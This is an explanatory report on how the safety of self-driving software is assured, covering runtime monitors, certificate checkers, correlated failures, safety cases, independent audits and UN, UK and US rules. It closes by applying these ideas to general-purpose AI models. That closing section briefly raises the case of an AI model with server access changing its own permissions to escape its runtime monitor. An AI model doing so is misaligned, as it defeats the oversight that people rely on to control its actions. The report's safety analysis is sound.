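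Aviation has used such designs for a long time. Jackson and colleagues describe the Boeing 777, which has a complex flight controller and a second one based on the older 747. The second controller keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier, simpler design. Taft (2017), in *Where the software meets the road*, notes that aviation may also require a monitor for off-the-shelf software that nobody can verify directly, and recommends the same for learned driving. (He works for AdaCore, which sells tools for writing safety-critical software.)

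Checking is harder in a car because the checker needs the positions of everyone else on the road. If it relies on the learned driver's own perception for these, it will repeat mistakes such as the 10-metre error above.

### Evidence that a checker can test

To solve this problem, Jackson and colleagues first tried giving the checker its own simple perception, but decided that it would not work. They want a checker to be simple enough to verify, to catch dangers in a wide range of ordinary conditions, and to leave the car alone when the road is clear. They argue that a conventional checker in a car can't do all three.

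Their example is lidar in snow, where snowflakes reflect the laser light. If the checker brakes whenever at least a tenth of the reflections come from nearby, heavy snow will stop the car on an empty road, but the car won't brake for a motorcycle that blocks less than a tenth of the beams. Raising the threshold makes the checker miss more real obstacles, and lowering it makes the car brake for lighter snow. Software that distinguishes snowflakes from obstacles would help, but would make the checker more complicated and probably too hard to verify.

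Certified Control requires the learned driver to supply evidence that its plan is safe. The checker only has to test this evidence, which is much easier than finding it, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving one. The evidence, called a certificate, contains the proposed action and a selection of sensor readings, which the sensor has signed electronically so that the driver can't invent or alter them.

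Suppose the car is about to continue straight and needs 40 metres to stop. The driver selects lidar points that cover the whole width and height of the lane. The checker confirms that every point is at least 40 metres away and that neighbouring points are no more than, say, 10 centimetres apart. Each point shows that a laser beam travelled at least 40 metres without hitting anything. Any closer object more than 10 centimetres wide and tall would have blocked at least one beam, so the lane contains no such object.

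The driver can leave out the reflections from snowflakes, because the remaining points are usually still close enough together. If it mistakes a fallen branch for snow and leaves that out too, the points will have a hole in them, and the checker will reject the certificate. The checker doesn't need to recognize snow or branches to do this.

Jackson and colleagues tested the design on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. They dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, and the checker correctly let the car continue. They then altered the driver so that it wrongly filtered out thin obstacles, and used plastic cables to represent branches. The checker detected the missing points and stopped the car.

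The checker had 32 lines of code, and the researchers proved by hand that it met its specification. The software that filtered out the snow and built the certificate had 2,162 lines. All but 98 of these came from two general-purpose libraries, so the team's own code was only about three times as long as the checker. But a conventional checker that filtered snow the same way would have relied on those libraries, so engineers would have had to verify them too.

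In another experiment, the certificate contained the driver's estimate of where the lane markings were. The checker tested whether the two lines were parallel, the right distance apart, and visible in the camera image. On recorded drives with openpilot, a driver-assistance system, the checker caught several mistakes, which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected certificates when a marking had faded or queueing cars hid the lines. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, which Jackson and colleagues considered too slow for a production car.

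A third checker combined the camera with lidar. The researchers laid one strip of tape on the floor and another on a raised platform, so that from the car they looked like the two sides of a lane. The checker rejected them as a lane because one strip was not on the ground. Such a check mattered because Tesla cars had steered towards concrete barriers, apparently after mistaking bands of sunlight for lane markings.

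These experiments show that the design can work, but tests with confetti and tape are weak evidence of how often it would stop a real car for no reason. The lidar certificate can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock, and it may miss an object that is tall but very thin. It covers only what is already in the lane, so it doesn't account for a pedestrian on the kerb who is about to step out. Jackson and colleagues also assume that the driver's decisions rest on reasons that engineers can write down, so an end-to-end network may be unable to supply a certificate at all.

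### How much to rely on the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue for relying as little as possible on the AI part. When testing can't establish a low enough failure rate, engineers have traditionally also relied on a detailed understanding of the design, which nobody has for a neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want confidence in the system to come from conventional components that guard the network.

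Bloomfield and Rushby also expect the public to demand much more than human-level safety. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said it would be a disaster if driverless cars caused even a tenth of Germany's 3,200 or so road deaths a year. They think driverless cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers. By the zero-failure bound, a fleet would have to drive more than 27 billion miles without a death to demonstrate a 100-fold improvement.

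Some systems are easy to guard. If a drone is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed area, an ordinary navigation system can track its position and override the AI at the boundary. A driverless shuttle bus can run on its own track, where it doesn't need to recognise cyclists. A car in traffic is much harder to guard, and Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements:

| What guards the learned driver | How the guard perceives the road | Their assessment |
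|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It has no guard | Nobody can give strong assurance |
| A checker of planned actions, such as RSS | Through the driver's own learned perception | Engineers can verify the checker, but it fails when perception fails |
| A simple emergency backup | Through conventional software | Engineers can assure it, but it may brake too often, too abruptly or too late |
| Both an action checker and an emergency backup | Through learned perception for the checker, conventional software for the backup | Engineers can assure the backup, and the checker should make it act less often |

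Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to combine the two kinds of guard, as nuclear power stations do. Suppose the learned driver sees an object, identifies it as an empty cardboard box, and prepares to drive over it. The emergency backup can't identify the object, so it would brake hard at the last moment. A checker with better perception could move the car into another lane well before that, so the backup would never have to act. They also suggest using different backups for different conditions, such as one for dense traffic and one for fast roads.

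The opposing view is that developers have to assure the learned part itself, by choosing its training data carefully and by testing and analysing it. AMLAS, the method from the University of York, does this for individual components. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that driving needs some of this work, because a guard that recognises more than the nearest large obstacle will probably need learned perception too.

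Emergency braking also deals with only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and tests by the American Automobile Association in which emergency braking did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions. Defenders of simple guards reply that a car can do little in the last second except brake or swerve, so the guard doesn't have to identify the cause of the danger. It does still have to select the right response in time.

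Even with a very good guard, someone still has to show that the learned driver rarely makes deadly mistakes. Suppose a guard prevents 99 of every 100 deaths that the driver's mistakes would otherwise cause. To reach one death per 100 million miles, the driver must still average a million miles between mistakes that would be fatal without the guard. With no guard, it would have to average 100 million, so the guard makes the claim about the driver a hundred times easier to support.

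### Components that fail together

That calculation assumes the guard is as reliable when the driver makes a mistake as at other times. Engineers often hope this is true when different teams build the two components. If each component misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same pedestrian in only one case in a million.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in a well-known experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simple missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million test inputs. The individual programs were quite reliable, but they failed on the same inputs much more often than if their failures had been independent.

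Some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two perception systems miss pedestrians only in the hardest 1% of cases, such as dark clothing in heavy rain, and each misses a tenth of those. Each system then misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall. Even if their mistakes within the hard cases are unrelated, both miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as multiplying their overall miss rates would suggest.

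Knight and Leveson studied ordinary programs, so their results don't give a figure for neural networks. Two networks may well have more in common than two students' programs if developers train them on similar images. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that different components usually do better together than one alone, but they object that nobody can feasibly show the failures to be independent or say how much a particular combination helps.

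This also affects RSS, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent sensing subsystems to detect every object. They say this would let developers support a target of one death per billion hours with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. Two subsystems that each failed once in about 32,000 hours would meet the target if their failures were independent. If one failure in a hundred affected both, they would fail together about once in 3.2 million hours, more than 300 times as often as the target allows.

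### Monitors on the road

Many ordinary cars already have a simple runtime monitor, automatic emergency braking, which checks the human driver. Bloomfield and Rushby report that a US rule will require it on all passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. A monitor works only when it is switched on, and Volvo's was off in the Tempe crash.

*SENTIL* (2026) tested a safety monitor running on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap hobby computer, in the boot of an autonomous vehicle during two hours of driving on public roads. The computer checked 60 safety specifications as the car drove, so computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. But the monitor flagged 23 violations, about one every five minutes, and passengers would not put up with a car that braked hard for each of them. Engineers would have to find out which violations involved real danger before they let such a monitor control the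 brakes.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that supervises perception instead of the planned motion. Several different neural networks detect objects in parallel, and one monitor excludes any network whose results differ too much from the others. A second monitor looks for objects unlike those in the training data. If it finds one, the car switches to conventional software that groups neighboring lidar points and classifies the groups by size and shape, with rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The system can also stop the car or call a remote operator.

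Aslam and colleagues report that both monitors worked in extensive vehicle tests. The first monitor can't catch the error if all the networks miss the same pedestrian, because then they agree. The conventional software defines pedestrians by their shape, much like the approach that gave the engineer trouble with dinosaur costumes and pushchairs. A crude definition matters less in a backup, since the car can stop for an object without identifying it, but the car will also stop for more objects that don't matter.

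Other monitors correct violations as well as detect them. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) describes one for adaptive cruise control, which holds a car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The monitor issues its own commands when the cruise control would break a minimum-distance rule. Engineers can specify this task far more completely than city driving because it is much narrower.

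### The dispute over "provably safe" driving

David Manheim thinks sceptics dismiss proofs about physical systems too quickly. In the essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, he argues that limited guarantees are feasible and useful as long as people state the assumptions. He doesn't claim that this would solve AI safety in general.

His proposal has three layers. The car's programs run on a verified operating-system kernel, which rules out certain software crashes and delays. Engineers establish how often the sensors fail and use redundancy and error detection to keep that rate low. Then a small, proven program lets the learned driver do only what RSS permits. If the sensors are right and other road users follow the rules, the car will not cause a crash. The remaining risk therefore comes mainly from sensor failures, whose rate engineers know.

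Such a guarantee would be useful even with all its conditions. If a car built this way hit another from behind, investigators could start with a short list of possible causes: perception was wrong, the brakes were weaker than assumed, or the car in front stopped faster than the rule allows for.

Sensing is the weakest layer. Even when a camera works, the network that processes its images can fail to recognise a person in fog. Manheim describes estimating engineering reliability as a solved problem, which is largely true for camera breakdowns but not for this kind of failure. He points to research that applies formal methods to perception, but the tools in the 2026 verification competition couldn't prove any traffic-sign network robust. Manheim defends an approach called "Guaranteed Safe AI", but Bloomfield and Rushby regard proposals for it as speculative.

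Another objection is that the monitor may brake needlessly. Suppose it checks the road ten times a second and wrongly detects danger in one check per million. It will then brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, this would happen more than 1,000 times a day. If a human driver following too closely then hit one of these cars from behind, under RSS the human would normally be responsible. People could be hurt even though the car had kept to its proven rules.

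Manheim admits that people could exploit a cautious car, for example by making it pull over unnecessarily, but he treats this as a nuisance and not a safety problem. That is reasonable on a quiet street but less convincing if the car stops on a fast road or in front of an ambulance.

The guarantee also depends on how other people behave. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains that the proofs behind RSS require every road user in the scenario, including those the car can't control, to obey certain constraints. Manheim replies that we call a person a safe driver even though someone else could crash into them, and that no car could meet a stricter standard.

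He later added exceptions to the essay for pedestrians who jump out outside a crosswalk, other things the car can't dodge, and other illegal acts. Read literally, these exceptions could apply to the woman in Tempe. RSS itself is stricter because it requires a car to avoid any crash it can safely avoid. But a monitor could have applied that rule only if it had information that she was moving into the car's lane, and Uber's software predicted this too late.

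## Safety cases and independent verification

A developer may have a proof that its car keeps a safe distance, passing results from thousands of scenario tests, and a good road record. Each is only part of the evidence needed to show that the car is safe, and someone still has to explain why together they are enough. Developers present this explanation and the evidence for it in a safety case.

### A small safety case

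Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle around the grounds of a hospital, by day, at no more than 15 miles per hour. The top claim of its safety case is that the shuttle is acceptably safe for this use. "Acceptably safe" is too vague to check, so the company defines it as injuring someone less than once per million miles on average. It then breaks the claim into smaller ones:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
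|---|---|---|
| The shuttle stops for anyone in its path | 3,000 test runs towards dummies without a collision | Every dummy was a standing adult, but many patients use wheelchairs |
| If a part fails, the shuttle stops safely | Engineers unplugged each sensor in turn, and the shuttle stopped every time | A camera with mud on its lens still sends pictures |
| Staff suspend the service in fog | A written procedure and training records | Nobody has checked what staff do on a foggy morning with forty people waiting |

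Engineers call such a doubt a defeater. With the wheelchair defeater, the test results remain valid but support a weaker conclusion. By the zero-failure bound, 3,000 runs without a failure show with 95% confidence that the shuttle hits fewer than one in 1,000 people, as long as those people resemble the dummies.

A defeater can also apply to the step from the sub-claims to the top claim. Even if all three sub-claims are true, a standing passenger could fall and break a hip when the shuttle brakes. The company could add a sub-claim that the shuttle brakes gently, but this makes the first sub-claim harder to meet. From 15 miles per hour, the shuttle needs under 4 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s², and about 11 metres at 2 m/s². The company might require everyone to sit and wear a seat belt. Having both claims on the same page makes this conflict easy to see. Separate teams working on passenger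 comfort and pedestrian detection could easily have missed it.

Real safety cases are far longer, but some have a similar structure. The *Driverless Safety Report 2025* from Aurora, which operates driverless trucks, has chapters on proficiency, failing safely, continuous improvement and resilience. The first two correspond roughly to the shuttle's first two sub-claims.

A mathematical proof is only a small part of a safety case. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI, points out that a proof shows that one formal model is consistent with another. The rest of the case has to show that the models match the real system and its real requirements, that the proof tool works, and that the company is running the version it verified.

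### Safety cases and checklists

A checklist might require the hospital company to run 3,000 collision tests, unplug each sensor and train its staff. The company has done all of this, so it passes. The checklist doesn't require it to explain why testing with standing dummies is good enough for a hospital. In a safety case the company has to give a reason, and a reader can see that it is a bad one.

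Checklists have advantages. Two inspectors are more likely to agree on whether a company ran 3,000 tests than on whether an argument is convincing. A list also reminds people of things they would otherwise forget, such as mud on a camera.

UL 4600, the US standard for autonomous vehicles, is an attempt to combine the two. Koopman led the writing, and the safety organisation UL first published it in 2020. It lists topics that a safety case must cover, along with many specific hazards and common mistakes that developers should consider. A developer can leave some of them out if it explains why they don't apply. The standard doesn't prescribe a design method or set a maximum crash rate. Developers can use AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 for the part of the argument about a learned component, while UL 4600 covers the whole vehicle and how people operate it.

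The standard also requires an independent assessment, and measurements that show whether the claims remain true in service. The hospital company could record how close the shuttle gets to people before it brakes. If the distance shrinks after a software update, the company has a warning before anyone is hurt.

Such measurements need their own evidence. The European Commission reported on some of them in an October 2026 paper, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises. Researchers tested how well simple measures separated crashes from normal driving, using recordings that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, which means it ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is good enough for a warning but not for predicting how many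 crashes a fleet will have.

### The Nimrod Review

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them have already decided that the system is safe, so they look for evidence that supports this conclusion and have little reason to look for anything else. Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment on independent programs with Knight, made this criticism in 2011. She argued that safety engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe.

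The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, probably because fuel ignited on a hot air duct. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence in the preceding years.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified". The Ministry's independent adviser, QinetiQ, approved the work without checking it properly.

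The Nimrod had both a safety case and an outside check, and neither helped. Haddon-Cave still wanted safety cases, but shorter ones that the people who operate the equipment could understand, and he suggested calling them "risk cases". A new name won't change much by itself, but it makes sense to ask people for a list of risks when they would otherwise write a defence of their product.

### Searching for defeaters

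Bloomfield and Rushby answer this criticism with Assurance 2.0, a method they introduced in 2020. The people who write and assess a safety case must actively search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the case, and record how they handled each one. They can refute a defeater with evidence, change the system or the claim, or accept the doubt as a small remaining risk and explain why it is small.

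To test the wheelchair defeater, the hospital company might run 500 more tests with a dummy in a wheelchair. If the shuttle hits the dummy four times, the defeater was right, and the sub-claim that the shuttle stops for anyone is false. The company then has to improve the shuttle and repeat the tests. It keeps the failed results in the safety case so that later readers can see that the first version of the claim was wrong.

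Assurance 2.0 also separates evidence from reasoning. On his SRI page, Rushby writes that people should judge the evidence at the bottom of the argument by how well it supports a claim about the real system, and the steps above it by logic. He says each step should be so simple that the claim above it must be true if the claims below it are. The argument in the standing passenger example would fail this test, because all three original sub-claims can be true while the top claim is false.

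The goal is an argument that no credible new information would overturn. Nobody can be sure of having reached it in an open context, because assessors can only examine doubts that somebody has thought of. Rushby mentions hearing that 26 scenarios covered half of all pedestrian accidents, while covering the other half took 5,287. Each of those 5,287 scenarios accounts on average for about one pedestrian accident in 10,600, so even a diligent search for defeaters will probably miss many of them.

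A safety case could also supply the initial confidence that a system has no faults, which conservative Bayesian inference needs. Rushby writes that if the case justified 90% confidence, engineers could reasonably expect a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure to run for another 10,000 without one. If it did, the longer record would support a prediction about an even longer period.

The 90% is difficult to justify, and Rushby expects less confidence for self-driving cars than for conventional systems. A long, well-organised argument doesn't make 90% the right figure. Even the flawed Nimrod safety case would presumably have given a high figure.

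### What an outside assessor can do

Independent verification is checking by people who did not build the system and do not answer to those who did. Companies may describe any such check as an audit, but outsiders can do four quite different things. For the hospital shuttle, they would work like this:

| What the assessor does | How it works for the shuttle | What it can detect | What it would probably miss |
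|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews the process | Reads records and interviews engineers | The company tested version 4.1 but runs version 4.3 | A hazard that every engineer overlooked |
| Reviews the argument | Looks for gaps between the claims and the evidence | No claim covers standing passengers | A false test result |
| Reproduces the evidence | Repeats the 3,000 runs, or recounts the results from the recordings | The company left out two collisions | The lack of wheelchairs, if the new runs use the same dummies |
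| Produces new evidence | Designs its own tests | The shuttle hits wheelchairs | A failure too rare to appear in a few hundred runs |

Reviewers can also examine the wrong process. Rushby thinks that Boeing made its mistakes with the 737 MAX in applying the standard for whole aircraft systems, not the one for software. An auditor who inspected only the programmers' work might therefore have written a favorable report.

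In the IIHS study of driverless cars, Teoh and colleagues reproduced part of Waymo's evidence by classifying the crashes themselves from the companies' reports. They could have detected a biased definition of a crash this way, but not unreported crashes.

Outside assessors who produce new evidence rarely have time to measure a low failure rate. An assessor who ran 300 tests of the shuttle without a collision could claim with 95% confidence only that it hits fewer than one person in 100, which is ten times weaker than the company's own result. The assessor would therefore do better to use the 300 tests on cases the company had neglected, such as wheelchairs, crutches and a patient who has fallen over. Someone who reviews the company's safety argument can suggest which cases to test, so reviewing the argument and producing new evidence work better together.

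### The audit of Aurora's trucks

In early 2026, Aurora hired the engineering firm Edge Case to audit its safety case. After three months, Edge Case announced that the safety case was "well-structured, substantively aligned with industry best practices, and actively maintained". Edge Case reviewed the structure of the whole argument but examined only a sample of the claims. It compared Aurora's work with several standards, including UL 4600 and ISO 26262, and with safety elements published by the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA.

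This was mainly a review of the argument, with a check that some of the claims had supporting evidence. The announcement mentions no test drives or simulations by Edge Case. An earlier audit in 2024 was closer to a process review because, according to a release on Business Wire, the auditors examined Aurora's safety management and interviewed staff, including the chief executive.

Sampling is reasonable when a safety case is too large to check completely, but it limits what the audit can detect. If auditors pick 60 of a case's 1,000 claims at random and find no problems, they can be 95% sure that fewer than about 5% of the claims are unsound, which still allows for nearly 50 unsound claims. If only one claim is unsound, and it concerns whether the trucks recognise a broken-down lorry at night, the auditors have a 6% chance of picking it. Edge Case chose its own sample, which is much better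 than letting Aurora choose. It could improve its chances of finding the most dangerous errors by picking the claims on which the most lives depend, but the announcement doesn't give the number of claims it checked or the method it used to pick them.

Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, also sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case's announcement states that he is not involved in selecting projects or in reviewing or influencing reports. Trucknews' *Third-party audit endorses Aurora's autonomous trucking safety case* attributes a similar statement to Aurora. There is no evidence that he interfered, and the companies deserve credit for disclosing the connection. But staff who know that their client's chief executive helps to oversee their own company may be lenient without being told to. The same findings would have been more convincing from a firm with no such connection.

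Edge Case also wrote that its findings emphasised the system's "readiness for America's highways". This goes beyond the findings, because a safety case can be well structured and up to date while the truck still has a dangerous flaw that nobody thought of. The audit is decent evidence that Aurora has thought carefully about its argument and maintains it, but it provides little evidence about how often the trucks will crash.

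### The United Nations rules

Governments can insist on an outside check, but they differ in when it happens and what it covers:

| Rules | Who has to be satisfied before the cars go into service | Main subject of the check |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | A government approval authority | Safety management, the safety case and tests |
| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | Whoever each country chooses | The same, if the country adopts it |
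| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The transport secretary | Whether the car can drive itself safely and legally |
| US federal law | The manufacturer | Compliance with vehicle safety standards, which the regulator may check later |

The two UN rules date from 24 June 2026 and share most of their technical content. A committee of countries that belong to a 1958 treaty adopted Regulation No. 185, and a committee under a 1998 treaty established the Global Technical Regulation (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). Once Regulation No. 185 is in force, it binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that each country can write into its own law (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

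Regulation No. 185 will take longer to come into effect than the month or so that UN News expected in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object, after which the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China, which belongs only to the 1998 treaty, told the UN working group that its national rules would build on the template and add more detailed provisions.

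Under both rules, manufacturers must show that a car is at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that the representative of Japan, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft's requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". A short track test cannot prove this, so the manufacturer has to argue that the car meets the requirement.

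The European Union had already taken a similar approach in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, its approval rule for fully automated vehicles. According to its preamble, automated driving is so complex that the manufacturer's documentation needs to supplement tests. This is sensible in an open context, because developers could train a car to pass a fixed test of twenty situations and learn little about how it handles others.

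The UN rules also let assessors run confirmatory tests. Under draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the assessor can choose scenarios based on the safety case's claims, including scenarios outside the operating domain. These tests could be the most valuable part of the system because they let an outsider try to disprove a claim by experiment. For example, if a safety case claims that a car never enters a flooded road, the assessor could test how the car responds to one.

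The same guidance lets assessors run these tests in simulation, within the capability of the tools they use. If they use the manufacturer's own tools, any mistake in the simulator affects both the original evidence and the check. Laboratories also don't have to be accredited under the international standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025.

Countries were still working out how to apply the rules in autumn 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UK pointed out that some requirements in No. 185 have no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. Japan asked for separate discussion of end-to-end systems, partly because investigators may struggle to find out why such a system made a mistake. Assessors would face the same difficulty when examining the system before any crash.

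The Netherlands proposed a management system for AI, which would regulate how companies handle data, train models and control changes. Companies would then not need special tests of AI products or new approval for each model update, which would save a lot of work because some update their software every few weeks. But Waymo's cars began to drive past stopped school buses after an update that had gone through the company's own release process, so approving the process instead of the update would not have caught the mistake.

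### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Section 1 of the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a test of whether a vehicle can drive itself "safely and legally". Section 2 requires the government to publish safety principles intended to make such vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The transport secretary authorises vehicles, and a company must take responsibility for how each one drives. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

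The Act leaves most details about evidence to later regulations. The law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland, whose 2022 report led to the Act, had recommended that companies submit a safety case.

The company knows much more than the assessor, which limits every outside check, and the Act deals with this problem more directly. Section 24 makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, to give false information about a vehicle's safety or to withhold information, and section 25 creates a more serious offence if someone then dies or is seriously injured. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents and find out what went wrong, without assigning blame.

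### US self-certification and the Cybercab

In the United States, manufacturers must themselves certify that each vehicle meets the federal safety standards (49 U.S.C. § 30115). They don't need approval from the regulator, NHTSA, first. If NHTSA doubts a certificate, it investigates afterwards.

Section 30111 requires federal vehicle safety standards to be "stated in objective terms". It is hard to turn a safety case into such a standard because an inspector can't measure whether an argument is convincing the way they can measure a car's stopping distance. According to Sidley, the US will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) states that a country that can't adopt a UN template of this kind gives the UN forum written notice of the reason.

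Tesla's Cybercab became a test of this system in September 2026, when Tesla began offering paid rides in the two-seat car, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car met all the federal standards, many of which assume a human driver. Within hours of the launch, NHTSA opened an audit of about 1,000 Cybercabs, according to *Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi service* in The Business Times.

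NHTSA is examining the data and processes behind Tesla's certificate, including whether Tesla decided that some standards don't apply to a car without human controls. If those standards do apply, Tesla could apply for an exemption, which would limit it to 2,500 vehicles a year. Amazon's Zoox certified its own driverless vehicle, withdrew the certificate after an NHTSA investigation, and received an exemption about a year later.

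The Cybercab audit is an outside check, but it concerns brake pedals and mirrors and won't establish whether the car stops for children. Even if Tesla convinced NHTSA on every point, passengers would know only that the car met standards written mainly for cars with human drivers. Koopman warned that Tesla could put large numbers of Cybercabs on the road while regulators spent years resolving the dispute.

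NHTSA is rewriting some of these standards. It has begun work on eight rules, including ones for brake pedals, windscreen wipers, lighting and mirrors, and has studied how 81 federal standards could apply to automated vehicles. NHTSA is also drafting separate rules to accommodate driverless vehicles, according to the Business Times. For now, the planned guidance on driving behaviour and safety cases is voluntary, and NHTSA is accepting comments on it until July 2027.

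Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that it should require independent assessment if it adopts safety cases, which could otherwise become "unreviewed self-attestations". It also wants objective criteria for comparing a car with a careful human driver. In its 2024 survey, 59% of US adults strongly supported a "vision test" for driverless cars and 20% somewhat supported it. Such a test would be a useful addition because an outsider could run it on every model and publish the results. It should not replace the safety case, because a car could recognise every object in the test and still fail to stop for a school bus.

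### What independence adds

One advantage an outside assessor has over the developer's own staff is that the assessor loses nothing if the release is late. An engineer who finds a serious fault a week before the launch has to disappoint her colleagues, and a manager may ask her whether it is really serious. An outside assessor can report the same fault without facing these pressures.

An independent reviewer also brings fresh assumptions. The shuttle's engineers may have used standing dummies for two years and stopped noticing them. A reviewer who sees the test track for the first time may ask why none of the dummies are seated.

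Payment can weaken the first advantage. If a company chooses and pays its auditor and decides whether to publish the result, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, and the public may see only the favourable audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there usually hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, some factories received randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

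The experiment changed several things at once, so the payment may not explain the whole effect. Pollution is also easier to measure than the quality of a safety argument. But the remedy could work for cars. Developers could pay into a fund, and a regulator could assign the auditors and send a second team to repeat some of their work.

Access is harder to arrange because assessors need training data, test failures and internal discussions that companies want to keep secret. The problem grows when one company supplies the driving system and another builds the car. In October 2026, the UK suggested that authorities might approve the driving system separately from the car. This could allow independent audits and avoid repeating the assessment for every car model, but the UK also noted that companies might withhold information from each other and leave it unclear who was responsible.

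An assessor with full access still has to understand the system. Few people can judge both a neural network's training data and a safety argument, and many of those who can have worked for the companies they would assess. They have also read the same standards and studied the same crashes. Koopman, for example, led the writing of UL 4600 and co-founded Edge Case, which used that standard to judge Aurora. His expertise is a good reason to take the standard and the company seriously, but an auditor that uses UL 4600 is likely to miss a hazard that its writers never considered.

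Suppose a safety case starts with 100 flaws and the developer's staff find 80. If an outside assessor finds four fifths of the remaining 20, only 4 are left. But if half of those 20 are of a kind that nobody in the field looks for, the assessor finds 8 of the other 10, and 12 flaws remain. A second assessor with the same training would find one or two more. It would probably be better to add people with different experience of the road, such as a firefighter who directs traffic around burning cars, or a hospital porter who pushes wheelchairs across the shuttle's route every day.

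## General-purpose AI systems in high-stakes use

The same general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, can summarise a patient's notes and repair a company's servers. Much of the argument about driving software also applies to it. It learned its behaviour from data, so nobody has a complete specification to verify it against, and careful development records don't show how often it fails. The zero-failure bound can be calculated from a count of prescriptions just as it can from miles driven.

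With driving, engineers can partly make up for the missing specification by limiting where the car goes, comparing it with human drivers, counting its crashes and working out a safe following distance from the laws of motion. They can rely much less on such methods with a general-purpose model.

### What driving has that a general-purpose model lacks

Waymo could start in part of one city and avoid snow. A general-purpose assistant has no such operating domain, because it accepts any text. Within an hour, it might get questions about a rash, a rental contract and a crashed database. Developers can train it to refuse some topics, but refusing is also learned behaviour and sometimes fails. A safety case needs "a given operational context" (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*), and nobody has specified one for a general-purpose assistant.

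Human drivers all do roughly the same job, and governments estimate how many miles they drive, so driving software can be compared with a human crash rate. No person does everything a general-purpose model does, so there is no overall human failure rate to compare it with. A hospital can still compare the model with its doctors on one task, and a software company can compare outages per thousand changes made by the model and by its own engineers. Even with such comparisons, a thousand hospitals using the same model might all make the same mistake in the same week, whereas doctors' mistakes are mostly separate.

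Crashes are fairly easy to count because they leave damaged cars and often a police report. If a model wrongly reassures someone with chest pain, that person may die at home without anyone learning about the conversation. In software operations, people notice an outage within minutes, but a security hole in code the model wrote could stay hidden for years.

The worst harms are too rare to measure by counting incidents. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe a law concerned with single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer would need about 300 years without such an incident to show with 95% confidence that its models cause one less than once a century. A bigger fleet shortens the wait for cars because their failure rate is measured per mile, but running more copies of the models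 doesn't help because the once-a-century claim covers all copies together.

Of the supports used for driving software, physical rules carry over best. A hospital can set a maximum dose for each kilogram of body weight, and a company can use ordinary code to stop a model from deleting customer data without a person's approval. Both rules are partial specifications that a runtime monitor can enforce. Such rules work for actions but not for advice, since no formula defines a falsely reassuring answer. The model must also be unable to change the monitor. A car can't change the laws of motion, but a model that repairs servers might have enough access to change its own permissions.

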